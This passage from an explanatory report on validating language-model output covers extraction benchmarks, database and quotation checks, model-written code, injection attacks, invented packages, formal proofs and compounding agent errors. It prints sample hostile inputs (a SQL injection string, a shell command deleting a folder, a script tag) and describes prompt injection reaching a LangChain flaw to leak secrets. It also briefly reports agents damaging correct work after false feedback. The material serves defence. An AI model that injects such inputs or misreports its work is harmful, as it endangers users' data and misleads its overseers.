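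Two unrelated benchmarks are named *ExtractBench*. Singh and colleagues cite the older one (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, February 2026) for the finding that leading models got only 4.6% of fields right. That figure mostly reflects invalid output, because every field of an invalid record counted as wrong. Six models extracted data from 35 PDF documents under five schemas. One schema, for companies' financial reports, had 369 fields and accounted for 84% of all the fields scored, and no model produced a valid record for it. Without that schema, the models got 28.0% of fields right. In valid records, they got 72.9% right, though these records tended to come from the easier documents.

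LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, published the other benchmark, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), in July. It tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, using a score that penalises wrong, missing and surplus values. LlamaIndex's own product came first with 95.6%, ahead of OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 at 93.6%. Several systems did well on short documents and badly on long ones, mainly because they left out whole records. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, fell from 87.9% to 27.9%.

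The company followed this in November with a harder test of newer models. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 61 of 100 documents without an error and GPT-6 Astra 59, the two best results. Astra's average score for individual values was 96.3%, but the documents hold more than 1,400 values each on average, so even a low error rate leaves many documents with at least one mistake. The documents are also artificial, and the researchers used trial runs to look for ones that few or no systems could extract perfectly, so models should do much better on ordinary invoices.

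One document in the set is an investment fund's report in which a later amendment replaces the original table of holdings, as a note on page 2 explains. A system that misses the note gives the value of one holding as 181,170 instead of the current 164,865. The same oversight makes 308 of the document's 3,986 values wrong, even though all the outdated figures appear in the report.

Filling in a refund record with four fields is far easier. Still, at a thousand emails a day, if 1% of the records had an error, ten would be wrong daily.

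### Checks against rules and stored data

The shop's program can test the values after it parses the record and before it pays. Such tests mainly catch errors that a programmer anticipated. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of silent failures in a working agent system that had thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks. The tests and checks did not prevent any of the failures the first time, but they stopped 87% of them from happening again. The most effective way to detect the failures was to have a person read the output.

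The simplest test is a range check. A 200-euro maximum catches a lost decimal point, but it misses 93.90 and doesn't check the order number. A lower maximum would catch more errors but would also hold up legitimate refunds for expensive goods.

Checking a record's fields against each other catches some errors. A record with the action "refund" needs an amount above zero, and one with "refer to staff" should not lead to a payment. If a customer returns several items, their prices should add up to the total. This check misses any wrong value that is consistent with the other fields. If the customer wrote that the lamp never arrived and the model put "damaged", the record is still consistent, and the shop may never search for the missing parcel.

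A lookup in the shop's order database is a stronger check because the data doesn't come from the model. The program can confirm that order 48213 exists, belongs to the sender's address and includes a lamp. It can also compare the amount with the price the customer paid or, as OpenAI advises for values the program already has, take the amount from the database and drop the field from the schema. The satellite study similarly compared extracted values with its measurement files. The written test records included a limit of 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity), which looked like the threshold for aborting a test, but the abort lines in the files were at 81.83 g and 129.69 g.

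The database can't show whether the lamp is cracked or whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. If the customer has ordered two lamps and the model picks the wrong order, every lookup still succeeds. A lookup can also return the wrong result without raising an error, as in Ye and Dang's queries, so the program should check that the returned order has the number it requested.

### Checks against the email

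Other checks go back to what the customer wrote. The schema can require the model to copy the words on which it based a value:

```json
{
  "order_number": "48213",
  "reason_quote": "arrived cracked",
  "reason": "damaged",
  "action_quote": "would like my money back",
  "action": "refund"
}
```

The program then searches the email for each quotation and rejects the record if one is missing. This catches invented reasons and requests, but not a misreading of words that are in the email. Suppose the email ended with "Please send a new lamp. If you have none left, I would like my money back." The second quotation would still pass, and the customer would get a refund instead of a lamp. The outdated figures in the fund report would also pass.

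An exact search can also reject good records. For example, a customer may write "39,90" where the record has 39.90. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that stopped an agent whenever its answer contained a number absent from the tool results. The monitor raised some false alarms because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as data. Calculated values are even harder to check, since no single passage contains them. A short email is much easier to search than a long document, where even finding the right passage is difficult. In the July *ExtractBench*, Zhang and colleagues gave credit only when a system had the right value and marked its exact place on the page, and the best system scored 46.4%.

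A required field causes trouble when the email doesn't contain the information. If a customer forgets the order number, enforcement prevents the model from leaving the field out, and an invented number is valid text. The remedy is to permit an explicit "unknown", which in JSON is the value `null`, and to have the program ask the customer when it finds one. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on crowded forms. Ferguson and colleagues score invention separately from omission because inventing a value adds false information, while omitting one loses true information. A shop can score the two separately in its own tests by including emails without an order number. Permitting `null` doesn't prevent copying errors, such as swapping two digits of an order number that is in the email.

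The last check is to extract the record twice and compare the results. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test in which seven models each extracted the same data from biology papers five times. Of the values, 76.4% were right every time, 19.2% were right only some of the time, and 4.4% were wrong every time. Repeating the extraction can expose the values that vary, although two runs can also contain the same mistake by chance. It is much less useful for catching values that a model always gets wrong.

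A second model from a different developer makes a better comparison, because related systems tend to share mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found this when they prepared the correct answers for their July benchmark. The November results also suggest that different systems often fail on different documents. The best system in *ExtractBench Pro* extracted 61 documents perfectly, but at least one of the top three did so for 84. A disagreement doesn't show which record is right, so the program has to pass it to an employee or settle it from the database. Two good models can also misread an unclear email in the same way. If a customer mentions two order numbers and complains about "the lamp", both models may wrongly choose the first, and the program will refund that order because the records agree.

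## Running code and commands that a model wrote

A wrong record in the refund pipeline causes at most one wrong refund, because the shop's own code determines what happens after the model replies. When the model also writes the code, a single output can cause hundreds of actions.

Suppose the shop has sold a faulty batch of lamps and asks an agent to refund everyone who complained. With tool calls, the model picks each lookup, refund and email from a fixed list of functions, and the harness receives every call separately. If the harness accepts code, the model can write a script instead:

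```python
for email in find_emails(topic="cracked lamp"):
    order = find_order(email.sender)
    if order.price <= 200:
        issue_refund(order.number, order.price)
        send_email(email.sender, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

The script contains a whole action chain, a loop that repeats it for every complaint, and a condition that skips expensive orders. But `find_order` returns the sender's latest order, so a customer who complains about a lamp that cost 34.90 euros and has since bought a chair for 150 euros gets 150 euros back. The loop repeats this mistake for every customer with a newer order before the model receives any results.

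The harness can also check less before the script runs. A tool call includes the refund amount, so the harness can compare it with the order before paying, but the script's amounts don't exist until the code runs. The shop can put the check inside `issue_refund`, where it applies to every call, but a Python script can also read files, contact other computers and install software unless something stops it.

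### Gains and costs of letting models write code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, made the early case for code with CodeAct, a method in which every action is Python code. They compared it with actions in JSON and in a fixed text format on 17 models. When a task needed only one tool call, most models did about as well or better with code.

The gains were larger on 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that typically required several calls to several tools and had to be finished within ten rounds. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of them with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text. It took 5.5 rounds on average with code and more than 7.5 with JSON or text. On single calls, the same model had done better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%), so code's advantage on the harder tasks probably came from the ability to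 combine tools. A script can store one tool's result in a variable and pass it to the next tool, or apply the same steps to a whole list.

Weaker models benefited less from using code. Claude Instant solved 31.7% of the harder tasks with JSON and 20.7% with code, and no open model scored above 16% in any format. All 17 models are long out of date, but the reason for using code has become more important as agents have gained access to more tools.

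Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, describes how direct tool calls waste tokens. The model has to read a long list of tool descriptions and every intermediate result. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another, the model reads the transcript and writes it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic's alternative presents each tool as a file of code. The model opens only the files it needs and writes a script that moves the data directly. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the tokens from 150,000 to 2,000.

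That example favours code, because an agent with fewer tools has less to save. Alper measured both methods over 50 runs each in an article also titled *Code execution with MCP*, updated in October 2026. Code reduced the average input from 15,417 tokens to 3,310, but the output rose from 87 to 192 and each run took 7% longer. Both methods succeeded every time, so the tasks were too easy to show which is more reliable.

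Keeping data away from the model also protects privacy. A script can take customers' addresses from the order database and pass them to the email function without the model reading them. But the model then can't notice a wrong value unless the script reports it back. Models often miss wrong values even when they read them, as Kraishan's experiment with faulty tools showed. Anthropic also warns that, unlike direct tool calls, running model-written code requires a sandbox (an isolated environment), resource limits, and monitoring.

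### Why programs should distrust model output

A program can run model-written code by accident if it pastes a text value from a valid record into a command. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) covers this problem in its guidance for software developers, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. Its main rule is to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate what the model returns before passing it on, because people who control the model's input can influence its output. In the refund pipeline, that includes anyone with an email account.

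The shop's program might look up the price of an order by joining pieces of text into a database query:

```python
query = "SELECT price FROM orders WHERE order_number = '" + order_number + "'"
```

With the order number 48213, this works. But the schema allows any text in that field, and a hostile customer could give the order number as `48213' OR '1'='1`. If the model copies it faithfully, the record is valid and the program sends the database this query:

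```sql
SELECT price FROM orders WHERE order_number = '48213' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after 48213 ends the value early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every order matches, and the database returns all their prices. A program that uses the first result may then refund the price of somebody else's sofa. The attack exploits the lookup that was supposed to catch wrong values. Security engineers call it SQL injection, after the language of the query.

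A parameterised query prevents it by sending the command and the value separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT price FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?", [order_number])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the value. The database works out the structure of the command without the value, so it treats a quotation mark in the value as an ordinary character. The database searches for an order with the number `48213' OR '1'='1` and finds none. A schema that permits only digits would stop this value too, but the shop can't restrict a customer's description of the damage to digits.

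A shell, the program that runs typed commands, creates the same risk. Suppose the shop prints return labels with the command `print_label`, followed by the customer's reason. If the reason is `cracked; rm -r labels`, the shell treats the semicolon as the end of the first command and then runs the second, which deletes the folder of labels. The program can avoid this by starting `print_label` without a shell and passing the reason as a separate argument. If it has to use a shell, it should escape the text, which means marking special characters so that the shell treats them as ordinary ones.

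Escaping is also the standard protection for web pages. An employee might open a page that lists refunds and the reasons for them. If a reason contains a `<script>` tag, the browser runs the code inside with the employee's login, which may be enough to approve more refunds. The shop's software should replace `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a bracket but doesn't treat as the start of a tag. OWASP recommends matching the encoding to the destination, because each destination has its own special characters. For example, escaping for a web page leaves a semicolon unchanged, but a shell would act on it.

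Separating a fixed command from its values doesn't help if the model writes the whole command, as in OpenAI's 2023 example of a model-written database query. OWASP describes a chat feature that turns users' requests into database queries. If a user asks it to delete all the tables and nothing checks the query first, the database will delete them. The developer can instead limit the model to a few fixed queries, or connect to the database through an account that can only read data.

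### The LangChain flaw of December 2025

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, had a flaw of this kind. It saves objects as text (serialization) and later rebuilds them (deserialization), and it marks the saved form of its own objects with the key `lc`. According to GitHub's advisory *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the functions that save data, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, didn't escape ordinary data that contained the same key. When LangChain loaded that data again, it treated it as one of its own objects and rebuilt it.

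After ordinary parsing, LangChain turned some of the data into objects, and an outsider could choose which ones. Positive Technologies' *Langchain · Langchain · CVE-2025-68664* notes that an attacker could use prompt injection to reach the flaw through a model's response. The attacker might then obtain environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys, and possibly run code. The `lc` key could fit in a schema with a free-form "details" field, but not in a refund record with four fixed fields.

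OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The rating assumes that an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. It lists the effect on confidentiality as high and the effect on data integrity as low, so leaked secrets were probably the main danger. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the first safe versions. LangChain fixed the flaw with ordinary escaping. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68664*, it now wraps any plain record that contains `lc` in a marker when it saves the data, and removes the marker on loading without treating the contents as an object.

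### Invented packages

Model-written code can also be dangerous without any hostile text in the input. Programs rely on packages, bundles of other people's code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Usually the installation fails, but anyone can register an unused name. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and uses it to get malicious code onto the computers of people who install the package.

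Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models name software packages that don't exist. They gave sixteen models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that a model had written from the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models were invented, 205,474 names in all. An attacker can predict some of these names because they recur. In a repeat test of 500 prompts that had led to invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten reruns, according to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025).

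In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. DeepSeek did no worse than the commercial models, but the best of the five only matched the best model of 2024. All five invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could catch users of several companies' models. More than half of those names differed from a real package's name by one character.

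About six months later, Churilov checked the invented names and found that 25 of 2,282 now belonged to a package. At least one of these packages had carried malware, and Churilov didn't inspect most of the others. The models also still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. So the attack does happen, but rarely, and trying to install most invented names still produces only an error message.

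These figures probably overstate the rate for a current agent, which can search the registry before it installs anything. None of the five models in Churilov's test could do that, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning. Small models that companies run on their own computers invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of the packages it named across four languages. A larger version with 6.7 billion parameters invented only 12.6% in Python but 44.8% in Rust, a less common language.

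Generated code can also contain security flaws, such as a query open to SQL injection. Spracklen and colleagues cite research in which early code-writing models produced code with a well-known type of weakness 40% of the time. That figure is too old to be good evidence about the models of 2026, but the types of weakness are ones programmers have always had to look for.

### Checking code before it runs

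The easiest check is static analysis, in which a program examines the code without running it. It can parse the refund script, reject any call to a function that isn't on a permitted list, and flag a query built by joining text together instead of using parameters. A list of permitted functions works better than a list of forbidden ones, because Python code can assemble a forbidden function's name while it runs. Static analysis would still miss the script's mistake about orders, because every function in the script is permitted and nothing in the code shows that the latest order might be the wrong one.

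The shop could find that mistake by running the script in a sandbox, on a copy of its database with a dummy payment service, and comparing the refunds with the correct ones. This works only if the test data include a customer who has bought something since the lamp. If the same model writes the script and the tests, it may overlook that customer both times. Programmers can test more cases with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. But fuzzing mostly detects crashes, and refunding a chair instead of the lamp wouldn't cause one.

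Anthropic compared fuzzing with other methods on 21 known logic bugs in widely used software, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports. A logic bug breaks a rule that the software is supposed to follow, often one that nobody wrote down. To get credit, Claude Mythos 5 had to find an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. Given only the source code, it found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct, while model-assisted fuzzing found none. When the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke, review found 20, informal proofs found all 21, and fuzzing found one.

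For the shop, this suggests that writing down rules such as "refund only the item the customer complained about" would help more than running more automatic tests. A reviewing model can then look for ways the script breaks those rules. Newer models are better reviewers even without the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs from the code alone, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs made public by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model could recall, Mythos 5.2 found five and Sonnet 4.5 found none.

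Invented packages need a different check, such as a dependency allowlist, which makes the installer refuse any package that nobody has vetted. Looking up the name in the registry isn't enough because, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, an attacker may already have registered it. *PackMonitor* (2026) applies the check during decoding, so the model can only write package names that are on the list. As with schema enforcement, the model may still choose the wrong one. If the list is a copy of the public registry, it may also include the attacker's package.

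### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification is the most thorough check. Someone writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do, and then proves that the program meets it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, including one with invented steps, and the model can try again.

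Until recently, formal verification took too much labor for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs that Claude produced for 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run parts of a library on generated inputs, and Claude turned these tests into specifications. Each proof covers all inputs up to 64 megabytes, not just those a fuzz test tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and show that the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error.

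Claude proved this for the compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs, so the proofs also cover any mistakes by the compiler. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines. That is too much for a person to read, but a proof checker can check it instead. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. According to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Random testing would hardly ever produce such a case.

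The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. It also covers only the property in the specification, so a library that reads 39.90 as 93.90 without crashing would satisfy it. A proof that the results are right needs a fuller specification. The same project completed one such proof, showing that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

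Google DeepMind went further in that direction with the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how agents running Gemini 4 wrote millions of lines of proof that the compiled library meets its specification. People worked with the agents on the specifications and reviewed the one percent of the code that an agent flagged.

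A proof also depends on the software around it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes reports fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof. Every Lean program needs this supporting code, and the proof rested on the assumption that it worked.

For most companies, the harder problem is writing the specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone has to define how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't foresee everything that happens once people use it. It is therefore more practical to verify the function that all the scripts call than to verify every throwaway script. The shop could prove that `issue_refund` never pays back more than the customer paid for an order, whatever code calls it. That proof wouldn't stop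 the script for the cracked lamps from refunding the chair, because the 150 euros it refunds is what the customer paid.

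## How errors add up over many steps

Tests and proofs deal with one function at a time, but an agent may need many correct steps to settle a single complaint. It has to find the order, read the returns policy, compare the price, issue the refund, update the ledger and write to the customer. One wrong step can spoil the result even if all the others are right.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a chain has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the chain succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next, the probabilities multiply:

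P(chain succeeds) = p × p × ... × p = p^n

At 99% per step, a chain of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

The success rate falls to a chosen level s after n = ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of finishing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress, because a gain of less than one percentage point per step can make the feasible chain ten times longer. For a shop to complete 99% of its 50-step chains, each step has to succeed about 99.98% of the time, which allows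 about one error in 5,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues present the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that the error rate stays constant and that no mistake is ever repaired.

### Adding a checker and a retry

Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors and has the model retry the failed step once. The probability that the model gets a step right the first time is 0.99. The probability that it gets the step wrong, is caught, and succeeds on the retry is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.00891. The chance of success is therefore 0.99891 per step, and the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.99891^50, or about 95%. Nearly all the remaining failures are errors the checker missed, so further retries would add very little.

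The gain is smaller if the checker makes some of the same mistakes as the model. Suppose half of the model's errors are misreadings that the checker would also make, and the checker catches 90% of the rest. It then catches only 45% of all errors, and the 50-step chain succeeds about 76% of the time. This is another reason to check against the order database instead of asking the same model again. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote among several answers from the same model let it complete only slightly longer tasks.

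Checkers also reject correct work. If one wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, a 50-step chain would have two or three false alarms on average. Often a false alarm only causes a repeated step, but it can do much more harm. *Agent Mesh* (2026) lists the effects of such mistakes in a system where agents write software. In one case, the checking layer had misdiagnosed which files were faulty and let the agent open only those. The agent used 107 turns without producing one accepted change, because the defect was in a file it couldn't read. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that damage a correct result after being wrongly told it contains an error.

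The calculation also assumes that repeating a step is harmless. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a retry pays the customer twice. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each refund its own identifier, so the payment service ignores a second request with the same identifier.

### Whether one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately easy task to test whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures could only come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

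When they answered without reasoning first, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to find out why accuracy fell. When all of those answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had lost some accuracy as the text grew longer. When some of the answers were wrong, the large models also did worse, and accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, because a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with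 more mistakes.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning never referred back to those answers. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns helped, while telling them to check their own answers solved only part of the problem. Keeping old errors out of the input is therefore especially important for agents that run on small, fast models with reasoning switched off.

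Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one reply. At a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better. But looking up numbers is much easier than handling complaints, where the agent must choose among many possible actions.

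### How success falls on longer tasks

Agents can also repair their mistakes, which the formula rules out. An agent that opens the wrong order may see that it contains no lamp and search again. If agents did this reliably, their success rate would fall more slowly with task length than the formula predicts.

The main data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

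Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes.

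Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard would predict about 6% at 12 hours.

In February 2026, Ord revised this view. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard can rise or fall during a task. The hazard is constant if the curve's shape parameter is 1 and falls if it is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives the values from Hamilton's analysis as about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If so, agents would do better than the constant-hazard model predicts on very long tasks but worse on short ones.

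The difference is largest when a task demands high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

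Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that such curves can't establish a falling hazard, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the shop's complaints are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 90%. The agent then succeeds in 63% of ten-step chains and 47% of 20-step chains. If all complaints shared one constant hazard, the 20-step rate would be 63% squared, or 39%. The hazard therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within each complaint. The agent fails most of the hard complaints early, so the long chains it completes are mostly for easy ones.

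Running each task twice can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a comparable two-hour task. If it falls, two successes should be rarer than that, because both runs have to get through the risky early part. Using this test, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, the results for five leading models suggested a rising hazard. Those results may also mean that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty, and in the newer release the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. It is therefore still unknown whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. A shop would learn more by running its own chains repeatedly than by extrapolating from a published horizon.

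### Why an average success rate hides inconsistency

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. In the benchmark, which resembles the refund desk, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help while following a company's rules and using its tools. The benchmark scores the final state of the company's database, so an agent gets no credit for merely telling the customer that it has paid. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

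To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The tester then averages over all tasks. Pass@k, by contrast, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, but not a shop issuing refunds, because the shop can't send a customer ten refunds and then keep only the correct one.

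Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k. Suppose one agent settles each kind of complaint correctly 90% of the time, and another always settles nine kinds correctly and always fails on the tenth. If all ten kinds are equally common, both agents average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The shop can send the tenth kind to an employee and let the second agent handle the rest, but it doesn't know which complaints the first agent will get wrong.

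Real agents fall between these two cases. Zhao cites research finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, that figure would be about 60%. Other research Zhao cites found that requiring four successes out of four made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, whereas under a constant hazard it would have been four times shorter.

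The broadest recent study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted each task five times, on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark. The researchers excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They turned off random token selection where the provider allowed it, but the outcomes still varied.

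Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness to small changes and the ability to predict when an answer is likely to be wrong. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Many models that coped well with tool failures did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which may be partly because the consistency measure gives full marks to a model that fails a task every time.

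The most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models tested broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether anyone reviews the result. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable in an unattended system. The study is good evidence that accuracy and consistency can differ, but weaker evidence of how consistent the latest agents are, because stronger models have come out since.

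### Documents that a model edits repeatedly

A document can also deteriorate gradually as a model edits it, unlike the chains described so far, which either succeed or fail. The refund ledger could deteriorate this way if the shop asked a model to reorganise it every week, using each version as the input for the next.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how errors add up in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by having models make edits and then undo them. A model might split an accounting ledger into one file per category and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the researchers needed no answer key. They ran ten round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and sheet music. For each field they wrote a program that compares content and ignores harmless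 changes, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

The scores fell more slowly than simple compounding would predict. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the content in every round trip, only 56% would have remained after ten. But the loss continued in a longer test, where GPT-5.4's score dropped below 60% after 100 edits.

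The averages are also misleading because the damage was rarely gradual. The strong models changed almost nothing in most round trips, but occasionally lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large failures caused about 80% of the total damage. The better models made about as many small errors as the others, but their large failures came later and less often. Because large failures are infrequent, a shop that inspects one ledger after two edits could easily find nothing wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents generally, with mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones. It recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, because checking only the final result can miss such failures.

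Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice. Having a language model compare the two versions is also an unreliable check. Laban and colleagues tried several general methods of comparison, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, and none explained more than 25% of the variation in the scores from their purpose-built programs.

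Models did more damage to longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered final scores by an average of 6 points, though the harness was basic and the researchers had excluded edits that a short program could do alone. The main exception to the damage was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

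The test is harsher than most office work, since few people restructure a whole document 20 times without looking at it. The models are also no longer the newest, and OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. But the shop doesn't need to risk its ledger. Ordinary code can add a line for each refund, and if a model must write a weekly summary, it can work from the original ledger each time, not last week's version.

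### Steps that fail but report success

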